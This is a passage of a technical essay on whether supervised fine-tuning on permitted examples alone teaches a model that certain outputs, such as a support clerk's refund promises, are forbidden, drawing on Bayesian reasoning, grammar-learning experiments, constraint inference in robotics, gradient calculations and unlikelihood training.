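$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1-p_i}$$

For a customer who asks about opening hours, $p_i$ is zero and the factor is one, so even ten thousand compliant replies to such questions leave the odds unchanged. But if half of all unrestricted clerks would promise a refund to a customer whose birthday present arrived smashed, each compliant reply to a message like hers doubles the odds. Four of these replies raise the odds more than 2,300 compliant replies to prompts that would lead one unrestricted clerk in a thousand to promise a refund.

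Compliant examples can therefore be evidence of a prohibition only if some of the prompts would make the forbidden behavior likely if it were allowed. This also helps a learner recognize accidental gaps in the retailer's collection. Staff who are allowed to write in verse almost never do, so a learner that knows this will not infer a ban from the absence of verse. The absence of refund promises is informative only because staff would probably have answered some customers' messages with a promise if they were allowed to.

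How the examples were selected also matters. If a manager picks 22 replies to illustrate a polite tone, they may lack refund promises only because she was choosing for tone. If she deletes every conversation in which a clerk promised a refund, she may also remove the prompts most likely to lead to such a promise. Keeping those prompts and writing replies that don't promise a refund would preserve the evidence that such promises are forbidden.

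These calculations describe an ideal learner that weighs explicit hypotheses. SFT only makes the tokens of the examples more likely, so experiments are needed to find out whether it has a similar effect. Some of the most direct experiments are about grammar, because children face the same problem when they learn to talk.

### Exceptions in grammar

English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because they also accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which few of them have heard before. Adults rarely correct children's grammar systematically, so a child somehow has to distinguish forms that are missing because they are unacceptable from forms that are missing by chance. Linguists call this problem Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker.

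The size principle suggests that a missing form becomes stronger evidence of a ban as examples accumulate. Verbs such as "hit" and "push" appear in about ten active sentences for every passive one. If any verb that allows the passive follows this ratio, each active sentence favors a ban on the passive by a factor of 1.1. Someone who has met "defenestrate" three times, always in the active, has almost no evidence against the passive, since the combined factor is $1.1^3$, or about 1.3. The same person has met "last" thousands of times without a passive, and would have met hundreds if the verb allowed them.

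Regier and Gahl applied this reasoning to the sentence "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", in which "one" means "red ball" rather than just "ball". In 2003 Jeffrey Lidz and colleagues had argued that children could not learn this from experience, because every red ball is also a ball, so the sentences they hear almost never contradict the broader reading. Regier and Gahl replied that the broader reading also predicts that "one" will sometimes refer to a blue ball, which never happens. They gave a Bayesian learner four equally likely hypotheses, one correct and three that let "one" refer to any ball, in a world with balls of two colors. After five sentences, the probability of the correct hypothesis rose from 25% to 91%. Recordings of two children contained 31 sentences of this form in 164 hours, so a child might hear five of them within a few days.

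The model is deliberately simple, with perfect memory, only four hypotheses and no sentences in which "one" means just "ball". It also requires balls of another color. If every ball in the playroom is red, both readings predict the same observations and the child learns nothing about which is correct, just as a language model learns nothing about refunds from questions about opening hours.

### What language models learn from missing sentences

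*Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (Leong and Linzen, 2023) tested whether language models learn such exceptions from text alone. Leong and Linzen asked 84 English speakers to rate active and passive sentences with 28 verbs from 0 to 100. For verbs of duration, such as "last", the passive scored 59 points lower on average than the matching active sentence. For verbs such as "emit", which some linguists had also listed as exceptions, the difference was only 8 points.

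They then trained five small models on 100 million words of web text, roughly as much language as a person encounters by adolescence. For each verb, they measured how much less probable the passive was than the active. The models' differences had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 models, trained on about 8 billion words, had correlations between 0.39 and 0.66, so more text did not bring the models closer to human judgments.

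The training text contained "last" in 5,666 active sentences and four passive ones. At the usual rate for verbs like "hit", it would have contained more than 500 passives. Yet across all the verbs, the ratio of active to passive sentences correlated at only 0.21 with the models' preference for the active. "Last" and "cost" had ratios similar to those of "resemble" and "profit", but the models penalized their passives much more heavily. The scarcity of passives therefore explains only part of what the models learned.

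In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) altered the training text to find the causes. They removed most passives of an ordinary verb, placed an exceptional verb in the contexts of an ordinary one, or added an invented verb that occurred only in the active, varying its frequency and contexts. With the unaltered text and a somewhat different set of sentences, the correlation between models and humans across verbs was 0.91. A much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous two, reached 0.68.

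Frequency and meaning each had a separate effect. A verb became less acceptable in the passive if the model had seen it many times but not in the passive, or if its contexts suggested that the action did not affect the verb's object. In "the meeting lasted an hour," for example, the meeting does not affect the hour. Neither factor explained the full difference between ordinary and exceptional verbs. Still, this is good evidence that ordinary next-word training can make a missing form improbable without any negative examples.

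A more recent experiment suggests that this does not always happen as a Bayesian learner would predict. Children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby" before they settle on "Mom made the baby laugh". According to one theory, called preemption, the second form is special evidence against the first because speakers use it exactly where the first would fit. According to a rival theory, called entrenchment, every use of "laugh" is evidence against the first form, including "The baby laughed".

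In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) trained small models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. A model trained on the full text correctly preferred "made the baby laugh" to "laughed the baby", and did the same for "go", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb, they then trained models on two reduced versions of the text. For "laugh", one version lacked all 99 sentences like "made her laugh", and the other lacked 99 sentences that used the verb in other ways.

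Removing the "made her laugh" sentences made "laughed the baby" less probable, whereas preemption should have made it more probable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from verbs such as "boil", which allow both "boiled the water" and "got the water to boil", that verbs used in one pattern tend to be used in the other, so the permitted form became evidence for the forbidden one. When they removed sentences like "made her laugh" for all verbs at once, they found some preemption, but the effect was generally weak.

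*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) presents causal evidence for preemption in large language models, so the matter is not settled. It also cites five experiments in which people learned artificial languages. All five supported preemption, and three found no effect of entrenchment.

Training on the retailer's compliant replies might make forbidden ones more likely. For example, "Billing will decide on your refund" appears where a clerk might otherwise have promised the money. An ideal learner would treat that reply as evidence that such promises are forbidden, but a model might learn mainly that messages about broken parcels call for replies about refunds. The grammar experiments don't show that this happens with prohibitions, but they do show that we can't assume a model trained with SFT will make the inference that the size principle supports.

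### Shortcuts that nobody takes

A learner can treat missing behavior as evidence of a rule only if it knows how likely the behavior would have been without one. Robotics researchers can sometimes calculate this because they know the demonstrator's goal. If the demonstrator is trying to reach a door quickly but always walks around a patch of floor, the patch is probably off limits.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behavior and infers the reward function, which gives a score to each course of action. Scobee and Sastry instead assumed that the reward is known and inferred the constraints. They modeled the demonstrator as imperfect but more likely to choose routes with a higher reward. A route $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$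 has the probability

$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all available routes. Forbidding something removes routes, which makes *Z* smaller and every remaining route more probable. The best explanation is therefore the constraint that removes the most probability without removing any route that the demonstrator took.

Suppose a robot has to get from the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right corner. It can move up, down, left or right, loses one point per move, and never visits a square twice, which leaves 11 routes. The shortcut along the bottom row takes two moves, and an unrestricted robot chooses it 67% of the time. The detour up one square, across the middle row and back down takes four moves, and the robot chooses it 9% of the time.

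Now an observer watches ten trips. The robot takes the detour every time and never visits four of the squares. The table shows how strongly the ten trips support a ban on each of those squares, compared with no ban.

| Square | Probability of the routes through it | Factor per trip | Factor after ten trips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bottom middle | 87% | 7.9 | about 940 million |
| Top middle | 6% | 1.07 | 1.9 |
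| Top left | 4% | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 4% | 1.04 | 1.5 |

The factor per trip is again $1/(1-p)$, where *p* is now the probability that an unrestricted robot would have used the square. None of the four squares appears in the demonstrations, but only the bottom middle one would have been useful, so only its absence is evidence that it is forbidden.

The result also depends on how strongly the demonstrator avoids extra moves. Once the observer accepts that the bottom middle square is closed, it expects the robot to go through the top middle square on 29% of trips. Ten trips that all avoid that square are then about 30 times as likely if it is also forbidden. But the penalty for extra moves may be larger than the observer assumed. If the robot loses two points per move instead of one, the factor drops to 1.7.

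Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. The algorithm adds one constraint at a time and stops when another would improve the fit too little. The constraints it found were all real, but it missed some, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a robot headed for the bottom right corner would hardly ever do that anyway. A support model trained only on ordinary tickets would likewise fail to learn a ban on refund promises, because replies to those tickets would hardly ever include one anyway.

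They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. In the simulations, fewer demonstrations and a lower stopping threshold both led to more false constraints.

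Without such a limit, the method would forbid every action missing from the demonstrations, since that always gives the best fit. Scobee and Sastry therefore start from simple constraints, each covering a single location, action or feature. The demonstrations must also contain no violations. If the robot crosses the bottom middle square even once, the algorithm can no longer infer that the square is forbidden. Similarly, one careless promise among several thousand staff replies would prevent a learner that treated every example as permitted from inferring that such promises are forbidden.

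*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) later extended the approach to systems in which an action's outcome depends partly on chance. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also builds on the same calculation.

### When the reward is unknown or the shortcut was unavailable

The grid calculation fails if the observer doesn't know what the robot wants. Suppose nothing is forbidden, but the robot dislikes the bottom middle square and loses five extra points for entering it. It will avoid that square on 96% of its trips. Ten trips without a visit favor a ban over this dislike by only 1.6 to one, although they favored a ban over indifference by hundreds of millions to one.

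A ban and a dislike lead to different behavior when the stakes change. If every detour took 20 moves, a robot that disliked the square would almost always cross it, while a robot banned from it never would. Similarly, the retailer's clerks may avoid promising refunds because their standard reply links to the billing form. On ordinary tickets, their replies would look the same whether they were following this habit or a rule. A distressed customer gives a clerk a reason to depart from the habit, so replies to her that still don't promise a refund are better evidence of a rule.

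Sometimes the demonstrator had no choice. If a shelf blocks the bottom middle square, we can't tell from the robot's detours whether it would be allowed to go there. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count both prohibitions and physical limits as constraints. In their example of a car, a driver may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below a certain acceleration because the engine can't deliver more. Treating the two alike is fine for predicting that car's behavior, but not for working out what a driver with a stronger engine is allowed to do. Similarly, if the retailer's clerks worked with a system that allowed only preapproved sentences, a language model trained on their replies could write sentences that the clerks could not, and it couldn't learn from those replies whether such sentences are forbidden.

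Observing people who want different things can help separate rules from tastes. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) point out that inverse constraint methods assume access to the reward behind the demonstrations. They instead studied users who had different goals but the same safety rules, and who compared pairs of trajectories (recorded sequences of situations and actions). If breaking a rule is bad enough to outweigh any personal goal, all users prefer every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, and a model trained on enough of their comparisons learns the same preference. But it may also learn the majority's tastes. In one test, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, and the model gave too high a reward to trajectories that suited that group's goal. This is not positive-only training, because the comparisons included unsafe trajectories.

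Another option is to give the learner unlabeled examples of what might have happened. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, studied learners that receive random permitted examples and must classify new cases as permitted or forbidden. Without further information, such learners fail even on very simple rules, such as a straight line that divides a plane into a permitted and a forbidden side. They can learn a very wide range of rules if they also get unlabeled examples from a reference distribution that covers the cases they will be tested on. They can then identify regions that contain reference examples but no permitted ones.

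For the retailer, the reference examples might be replies that an unrestricted model wrote to the same customers. Nobody would have to label them. If many of them promised refunds and the staff's replies never did, the difference would suggest a rule against promising refunds. But a model's replies also differ from those of human staff in tone, length and vocabulary, and these differences might suggest many other rules.

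Inventing negative examples takes less effort, but it works only in some domains. In *LATMOS*, Zhan, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognize correct executions of a robot's task from successful demonstrations alone. They copied the beginning of each demonstration, continued it with random observations and labeled the random part as wrong. The method depends on almost any random sequence failing at the task. Random words would also make a bad reply to a customer, but they would teach a model to avoid gibberish, not refund promises. Random sampling will almost never produce a fluent refund promise, which differs from a permitted reply in only a few words.

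### Adding undesirable trajectories

Because inferring constraints from good demonstrations is difficult, some researchers collect bad ones as well. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that existing methods for inferring constraints need restrictive assumptions or more expert demonstrations than is realistic. They instead have people compare trajectories and label them as safe or unsafe.

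*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) studies how much a learner can gain from a small number of bad examples. The learner receives a large collection of trajectories that all achieve the task reasonably well but vary in how badly they violate safety limits. It also receives up to 50 "non-preferred" trajectories, which achieve the task but violate the limits by a wide margin. It gets no scores for reward or safety and can't try out actions during training.

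The method, OSIL, first trains a cost model to give non-preferred trajectories a higher total cost than trajectories from the large collection. It then trains the robot's controller with a loss that rewards imitating the large collection and penalizes actions that the cost model predicts will lead to high costs later. Because nobody labels the individual mistakes, the cost model has to infer which actions made a trajectory non-preferred.

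Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks. Three required a robot to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and three required it to navigate without entering hazardous areas or hitting obstacles. Plain imitation of the large collection earned high rewards but often broke the limits. OSIL kept the reward high and came close to the safety of a method that had access to the true rewards and costs. Burnwal and colleagues report that, averaged over the tasks, OSIL outperformed the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. On one of the speed tasks, though, most of the competing methods also learned to stay within the limit.

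In a task where a robot circles an area without crossing its boundaries, the learner received a large collection of 673 trajectories and 5, 10, 20 or 50 non-preferred ones. Its safety gradually declined with fewer non-preferred trajectories, because they covered fewer kinds of bad behavior, but it still did better than the competing methods at every size. It also did better than them when 20% of the non-preferred trajectories were mislabeled, although its performance dropped as the share of wrong labels rose.

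How well the examples covered bad behavior mattered, as well as how many there were. In a further test on two navigation tasks, the non-preferred trajectories were both unsafe and bad at the task, and the large collection also included poor performances. None of the methods learned to behave safely. There are many ways to perform badly, such as standing still or wandering off, and a few dozen examples could not represent them all while also showing what was unsafe. The reply that both insults a customer and promises her a refund has the same weakness.

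The cost model could also make a robot too cautious. On two of the navigation tasks, OSIL stayed safe but earned less reward than a version that used the true costs, presumably because it had learned to avoid some harmless behavior.

These experiments show that a few undesirable trajectories can greatly improve imitation of a mixed collection, but not that bad examples are necessary when all the demonstrations are good. The plain imitator in the comparison learned from trajectories that included many violations, so it would be expected to reproduce them. Burnwal and colleagues did not train an imitator on the safe trajectories alone, which would have been comparable to training on the retailer's compliant replies.

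## What imitation does to the probability of forbidden outputs

SFT adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples, rather than weighing hypotheses as an ideal learner would. In a small case, we can calculate how one adjustment changes the probability of a forbidden reply.

### One step of imitation

A model first computes a score for each option, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. If option *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

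$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a language model the options are tokens, but the calculation is easier to follow with a few complete replies. If the trainer imitates reply A, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_A$, or $-z_A + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its slope with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = A \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

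A training step of size $\eta$ moves each score against its slope, so the score of A rises by $\eta(1 - p_A)$ and every other score falls by $\eta p_i$. Each fall depends only on how probable that alternative already was, not on whether it is forbidden, clumsy or just as good as A. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about tokens. Cross-entropy pushes down the tokens that a trainer wants to suppress, but it treats them like the far more numerous irrelevant ones.

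Suppose that the customer with the smashed parcel could receive one of four replies:

- A (permitted): "I have sent your request to billing, who will decide on your refund."
- B (permitted): "You can apply for a refund with the form on our website."
- C (a near miss, forbidden): "I have sent your request to billing, who will approve your refund."
- D (irrelevant): "Our stores open at nine."

The model gives four replies, A to D, probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.20, and the trainer takes one step of size 1 on A. If each reply has its own independent score, the score of C falls by 0.30. To find the new probabilities, we multiply each reply's old probability by *e* raised to the reply's change in score, then divide by the total. For C, the product is $0.30 \times e^{-0.30} = 0.222$. The total for all four is 1.154, so C's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.193.

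In this case imitation lowers the probability of C by more than a third, as the retailer wants. But it also lowers the probability of B, a good reply, from 0.20 to 0.14, exactly as much as it lowers D's. To keep B likely, the trainer has to train the model to imitate B too.

The push against a promise is proportional to the promise's probability. If a promise has a probability of 0.60, a permitted reply 0.10 and some other reply 0.30, one training step on the permitted reply lowers the promise's probability to 0.41. If the promise has a probability of 0.001, the same step lowers its score by only 0.001. Like the size principle, this favors training on prompts where a promise is likely, since training on permitted replies to ordinary tickets does almost nothing directly to make promises less likely.

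An output's probability can rise even when its score falls. Suppose the model answers a message with a harmless stock phrase 85% of the time, a promise 10% of the time and the clerk's actual reply 5% of the time. One training step on the clerk's reply lowers the promise's score, but it takes so much probability from the stock phrase that the promise's probability rises to about 16%.

### When permitted and forbidden replies share features

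Replies don't have independent scores in a neural network, because the same parameters contribute to all of them. A simple way to represent this is to describe each reply *i* by a list of features $\phi_i$ and to compute its score as $z_i = w \cdot \phi_i$, where the weights *w* are the same for every reply. If each list has length 1, the overlap $K_{ij} = \phi_i \cdot \phi_j$ is 1 for identical replies and 0 for replies with nothing in common. A step on A changes the weights by $\eta(\phi_A - \sum_j p_j \phi_j)$, so the score of reply *i* changes by

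$$\Delta z_i = \eta \left( K_{iA} - \sum_j p_j K_{ij} \right)$$

A and C differ in a word or two, so let their overlap be 0.8, and let the overlap between any other two outputs be zero. The score of C then changes by $0.8 - (0.30 \times 0.8 + 0.30 \times 1) = 0.26$. It goes up because C gains 0.8 from its resemblance to A and loses only 0.54.

| Reply | Before | Score change, independent | After | Score change, overlap 0.8 | After |
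|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A (permitted, imitated) | 0.300 | +0.70 | 0.524 | +0.46 | 0.399 |
| B (permitted) | 0.200 | −0.20 | 0.142 | −0.20 | 0.137 |
| C (near miss) | 0.300 | −0.30 | 0.193 | +0.26 | 0.326 |
| D (irrelevant) | 0.200 | −0.20 | 0.142 | −0.20 | 0.137 |

Training the model to imitate only A has made the forbidden reply, C, more likely. With these numbers, this happens only when the overlap exceeds about 0.66. A and C began equally likely, and A is now more likely than C, but a customer is still more likely than before to receive the promise in C.

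If the trainer repeats the step three more times, the probability of C goes to 0.323, 0.307 and then 0.287, which is below its starting point. With independent scores, it would have fallen to 0.070 by then. Enough training on this one prompt would drive C toward zero in both cases, but after four steps with overlap, the forbidden C is still more than four times as likely as the permitted B.

In language models, near misses also gain probability for a more direct reason. A and C both begin with "I have sent your request to billing, who will". Imitating A raises the probability of that whole opening and lowers the probability of "approve" only where the two replies first differ. Suppose the probability of the opening rises from 2% to 4%, while the chance of continuing with the forbidden wording drops from 40% to 30%. The probability of the full forbidden promise then rises from 0.8% to 1.2%,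 because the model writes the opening twice as often and is only a quarter less likely to continue it that way.

### Measurements during fine-tuning

Before proposing a contrastive loss in *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) measured how training only on preferred replies affects the probability of rejected ones. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, on the chosen replies in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which pairs a chosen and a rejected reply to each prompt. Their graph shows the log-probabilities of both kinds of reply rising together during training, with the rejected replies ending up about as likely as the chosen ones. Some rejected replies were even more likely than their chosen counterparts.

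Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the probability of rejected replies to the absence of any direct penalty on tokens outside the example. That isn't quite right, because the slope of the loss with respect to every other token's logit is that token's probability, not zero. This penalty applies to good and bad alternatives alike, and a rejected reply's resemblance to the chosen replies can outweigh it. "Rejected" also means only that a person preferred the other reply, so many rejected replies are acceptable. Chosen and rejected replies are both turns in a dialogue, so part of the rise may come from the model learning to write dialogue.

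A more detailed study found the same initial rise in the probability of rejected replies, followed by a decline. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preferred replies from one of two preference datasets, HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of several kinds of reply to 500 of the training prompts. The preferred replies became more likely throughout. The rejected replies, paraphrases of the preferred ones and even unrelated English sentences became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. Random strings of words became less likely from the start.

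Ren and Sutherland explain the pattern with a version of the calculation above that replaces the overlap with a measured similarity between examples. Training on an example raises the probability of whatever the model treats as similar and lowers the probability of everything else. As the model fits its examples better, the upward effect weakens and the downward effect prevails. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same calculation to models that refuse harmless requests, but only to the first token of each reply.

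How soon the decline begins therefore matters. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reports that the decline began later for preferred replies borrowed from other conversations than for generic English sentences, which resemble the training replies less. It concludes that SFT raises the probability of a wide range of similar replies early on, regardless of their subtler faults, and gives this as one reason SFT alone may not be enough for alignment. A retailer that trains on its data for one or two passes might stop while promises are still more likely than before training, or well after their probability has started to fall, and the average curves can't show which will happen for a particular prohibition.

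How much training on one reply affects another depends on how similar the two are to the model, which may differ from how similar they seem to a person. Ren and Sutherland found that training on one reply written by ChatGPT strongly affected the probability of other ChatGPT replies, however different their meanings were. If style matters more than meaning, training on thousands of polite replies that promise nothing could make a refund promise in the same polite house style more likely.

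Replies that were the right answers to other training prompts kept rising in probability throughout the experiments, because training also imitated them directly on those prompts. This is a problem for prohibitions that depend on circumstances. For instance, imitating correct offers of compensation to an airline's gold members could make the same offers more likely for regular members who aren't entitled to them. The training data would have to include enough correct replies to regular members to teach the difference.

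SFT also changes much more than the decisive words. *SRFT* (2025) compared token probabilities in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before and after training. SFT shifted them substantially throughout the response, while reinforcement learning changed only a small subset of tokens. Similarly, most of what a support model learns from a clerk's reply concerns greetings, word order and tone, and little concerns the point where the clerk might have promised something.

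### Mistakes that the examples never contain

So far the model has been choosing its next word after text a clerk wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If it starts a reply with "Good news about your refund!", an opening no clerk ever wrote, the training data doesn't show how a clerk would recover from it.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed this problem for robots and game players. Suppose a learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of $\epsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert encounters, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over *T* steps, the probability of leaving the expert's path at least once is at most $T\epsilon$. After leaving it, the learner is in unfamiliar territory and might do everything wrong, at a cost of up to *T*. If $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert, then

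$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

Doubling the length of a task can thus quadruple the number of extra mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, a learner that always returned to the expert's path at once would make 0.1 mistakes on average, but the bound allows 10. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number is about 4.7 for the same values. This can happen, for instance, when each output must copy the one before it, so that one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse it.

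Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that first trains a learner on the expert's demonstrations. The learner then acts on its own, the expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the algorithm retrains the learner with these labels added to the data. If *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately after it, the extra cost grows with $uT\epsilon$ instead of $T^2\epsilon$. The improvement is large if the expert can recover quickly, but there may be none if a single mistake is irreparable.

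In the racing game Super Tux Kart, whose track floats in space, a learner trained only on a human's laps kept falling off. More laps didn't help, because they were all similar and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which also trains the learner on what the expert would do in situations the learner itself reaches, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that ended up right against one had no example of how to get free. DAgger collected such situations and taught the learner how to escape them. The gain was much smaller on a task closer to writing, in which a program read handwritten words one character at a time. There, DAgger raised the share of characters read correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%.

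DAgger trains the learner to imitate only the expert's actions, but in situations the learner's own mistakes have led to. The retailer could do the same by letting its assistant draft replies, stopping a draft after "Good news about your refund!" and having a clerk finish it: "Billing has received your request and will write to you with a decision." If the loss covers only the clerk's words, the model learns the correction without learning to make the mistake. Part of what positive-only training lacks is therefore examples of good behavior in bad situations, and more demonstrations can provide them if someone collects them in those situations.

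Later work disputes how general the quadratic bound is. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the bound to the learner's inability to get back on track, but also proves that being able to query the expert gives no advantage in the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reanalyzed imitation with the logarithmic loss that language models use. If the total reward for a task has a fixed range, and the learner's class of possible policies includes the expert's and isn't too complex, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the task's length. When they trained a simulated walker and an Atari player, performance was independent of length or slightly better on longer tasks. In simple language-generation tests, it was largely independent of length, with some complications. *Computational-Statistical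 Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that if the class doesn't include the expert's policy, next-token training can get worse with length.

For a prohibition there is an even simpler guarantee. Suppose the staff never break the rule, and let $\kappa$ be the average amount by which the model's loss on a whole reply exceeds that of a perfect imitator. Any probability that the model gives to forbidden replies is missing from the permitted ones, which raises its loss. On prompts like those the staff answered, the chance of a violation is therefore at most

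$$1 - e^{-\kappa}$$

An excess loss of 0.05 per reply limits violations to about 5%, however long the replies are. Near-perfect imitation is therefore enough on familiar prompts, even without negative examples. But an excess loss of 0.03 per token adds up to 3 over a hundred tokens, which raises the bound to 95%, too high to be useful. The bound also doesn't apply to tempting prompts if the staff's tickets contained none.

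### Synthesized bad driving

Researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo added invented mistakes to their training data to fill the gap in their demonstrations. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) had about 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to 60 days of driving. A model trained only to imitate these examples could follow lanes and stop at red lights, but it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

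They took recorded drives, shifted the car by up to half a meter and turned it by up to 60 degrees near the middle of its path, then fitted a smooth path back to the original destination. In some of these altered drives, the car hit other vehicles or left the road. They also added losses that penalized any predicted overlap between the car and other objects or off-road areas. The expert data contained no collisions, so without the altered drives the collision loss would soon have had almost nothing to correct.

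Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of the model in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation:

| Training | Recovered after starting off course | Hit a parked car |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation only | 0% | about half |
| Altered drives added | 50% | about half |
| Penalties added as well | 50% | about half |
| Same, with imitation at half weight | 100% | about half |
| Same penalties, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | 100% | 10% |

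The altered drives alone taught the car to recover in half of the cases, which fits the explanation that imitation had failed because it lacked examples of recovery. They did not stop the car from hitting parked cars, and adding penalties did not help while the model was still imitating every altered drive. Some of those drives included collisions, so the imitation loss conflicted with the penalties. Collisions became rare only when training left out the imitation loss half the time.

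This is good evidence that demonstrations of correct driving were not enough and that penalties on bad driving could help. It doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because no version was trained with them but without the altered drives. The 10% rate is only two runs out of 20, and in some runs the car approached too fast for anyone to avoid a crash. The final model also twice tried to squeeze past a slow car and grazed the edge of the road. The version with imitation at half weight did better in that situation.

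Imitators are usually tested on how accurately they predict an expert's recorded behavior, but the model that does better on this test can perform worse when it acts on its own. On 10,000 recorded examples of expert driving, the pure imitator predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final model but drove far worse. A support model's loss on held-out staff replies could mislead a retailer in the same way, because it measures how well the model continues a clerk's text, not what happens when the model continues its own.

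The method is harder to apply to refund promises. Software can generate a collision by moving a car half a meter and detect it by checking whether two boxes on a map overlap, but it has no similarly simple way to produce or recognize a plausible promise.

### Mistakes in the pretraining data

When a kart leaves the track, the model driving it is in a situation absent from its training data. It is much less clear that this is true of a language model that has just written a sentence it shouldn't have. Pretraining text is full of errors, and of people who correct themselves, apologize for a misleading email or explain that they spoke too soon. A large model might therefore be able to take back "Good news about your refund!" even if the retailer's data contains no such case, and a little fine-tuning might be enough to bring out this ability.

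This weakens the analogy with driving, but a model that has seen mistakes hasn't necessarily learned to avoid them. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model pretrained on web text, on Wikipedia articles. In human-written text, about 1% of four-token sequences repeated an earlier one in the same passage. When the model always chose its most probable next token, 51% did. Sampling from its 50 most probable tokens reduced this to under 2%, so the repetition was partly due to how the software selected tokens. GPT-2 is also very small by current standards. Still, pretraining and imitating text that rarely repeats itself had not made repetition improbable enough to keep it from often being the model's first choice.

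A model can also learn a mistake in pretraining. Ren's thesis describes a model that tried to import a function called "fscore" from a Python library that has no such function. The model may have picked up the name from forum posts that casually discuss "fscore". Nothing in such posts shows that the name is wrong in working code, and imitating good answers about similar topics may even make the model more likely to use it. Hamdan and Yuret likewise found that training on correct answers did little to make plausible wrong ones less likely.

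The benefit of pretraining probably varies with the subject. Li, Qiu and colleagues found in *Beyond Log Likelihood* that the best loss for SFT depends on how much the model already knows. Losses that rely on its existing predictions work better where pretraining data was extensive, and losses that push against those predictions work better where it was scarce. The web has extensive material on customer service in general, but it doesn't include this retailer's rule about who may grant refunds. Support staff elsewhere promise refunds every day and are allowed to, so the most familiar continuation of "Good news about your refund!" is that the money is on its way.

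## Training losses that lower the probability of forbidden outputs

If a refund promise is the most familiar continuation, the retailer can collect examples of such promises and train the model to make them less likely. The simplest way would be to reverse the sign of the cross-entropy loss, so that training lowers the promise's probability. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so cutting that probability from one in a million to one in a billion would reduce the loss as much as cutting it from one in two to one in two thousand. Researchers have designed several losses that work better. They differ mainly in when they stop lowering the promise's probability and how they affect other replies.

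### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. They kept the cross-entropy loss on the correct next token $y_t$ and added a penalty on a set $\mathcal{C}_t$ of unwanted tokens, which they called negative candidates. If $p(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at step $t$, the loss is

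$$L_t = -\log p(y_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty for an unwanted token is 2.3 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and only 0.01 at 0.01, so the loss does little to further reduce the probability of a token that is already rare.

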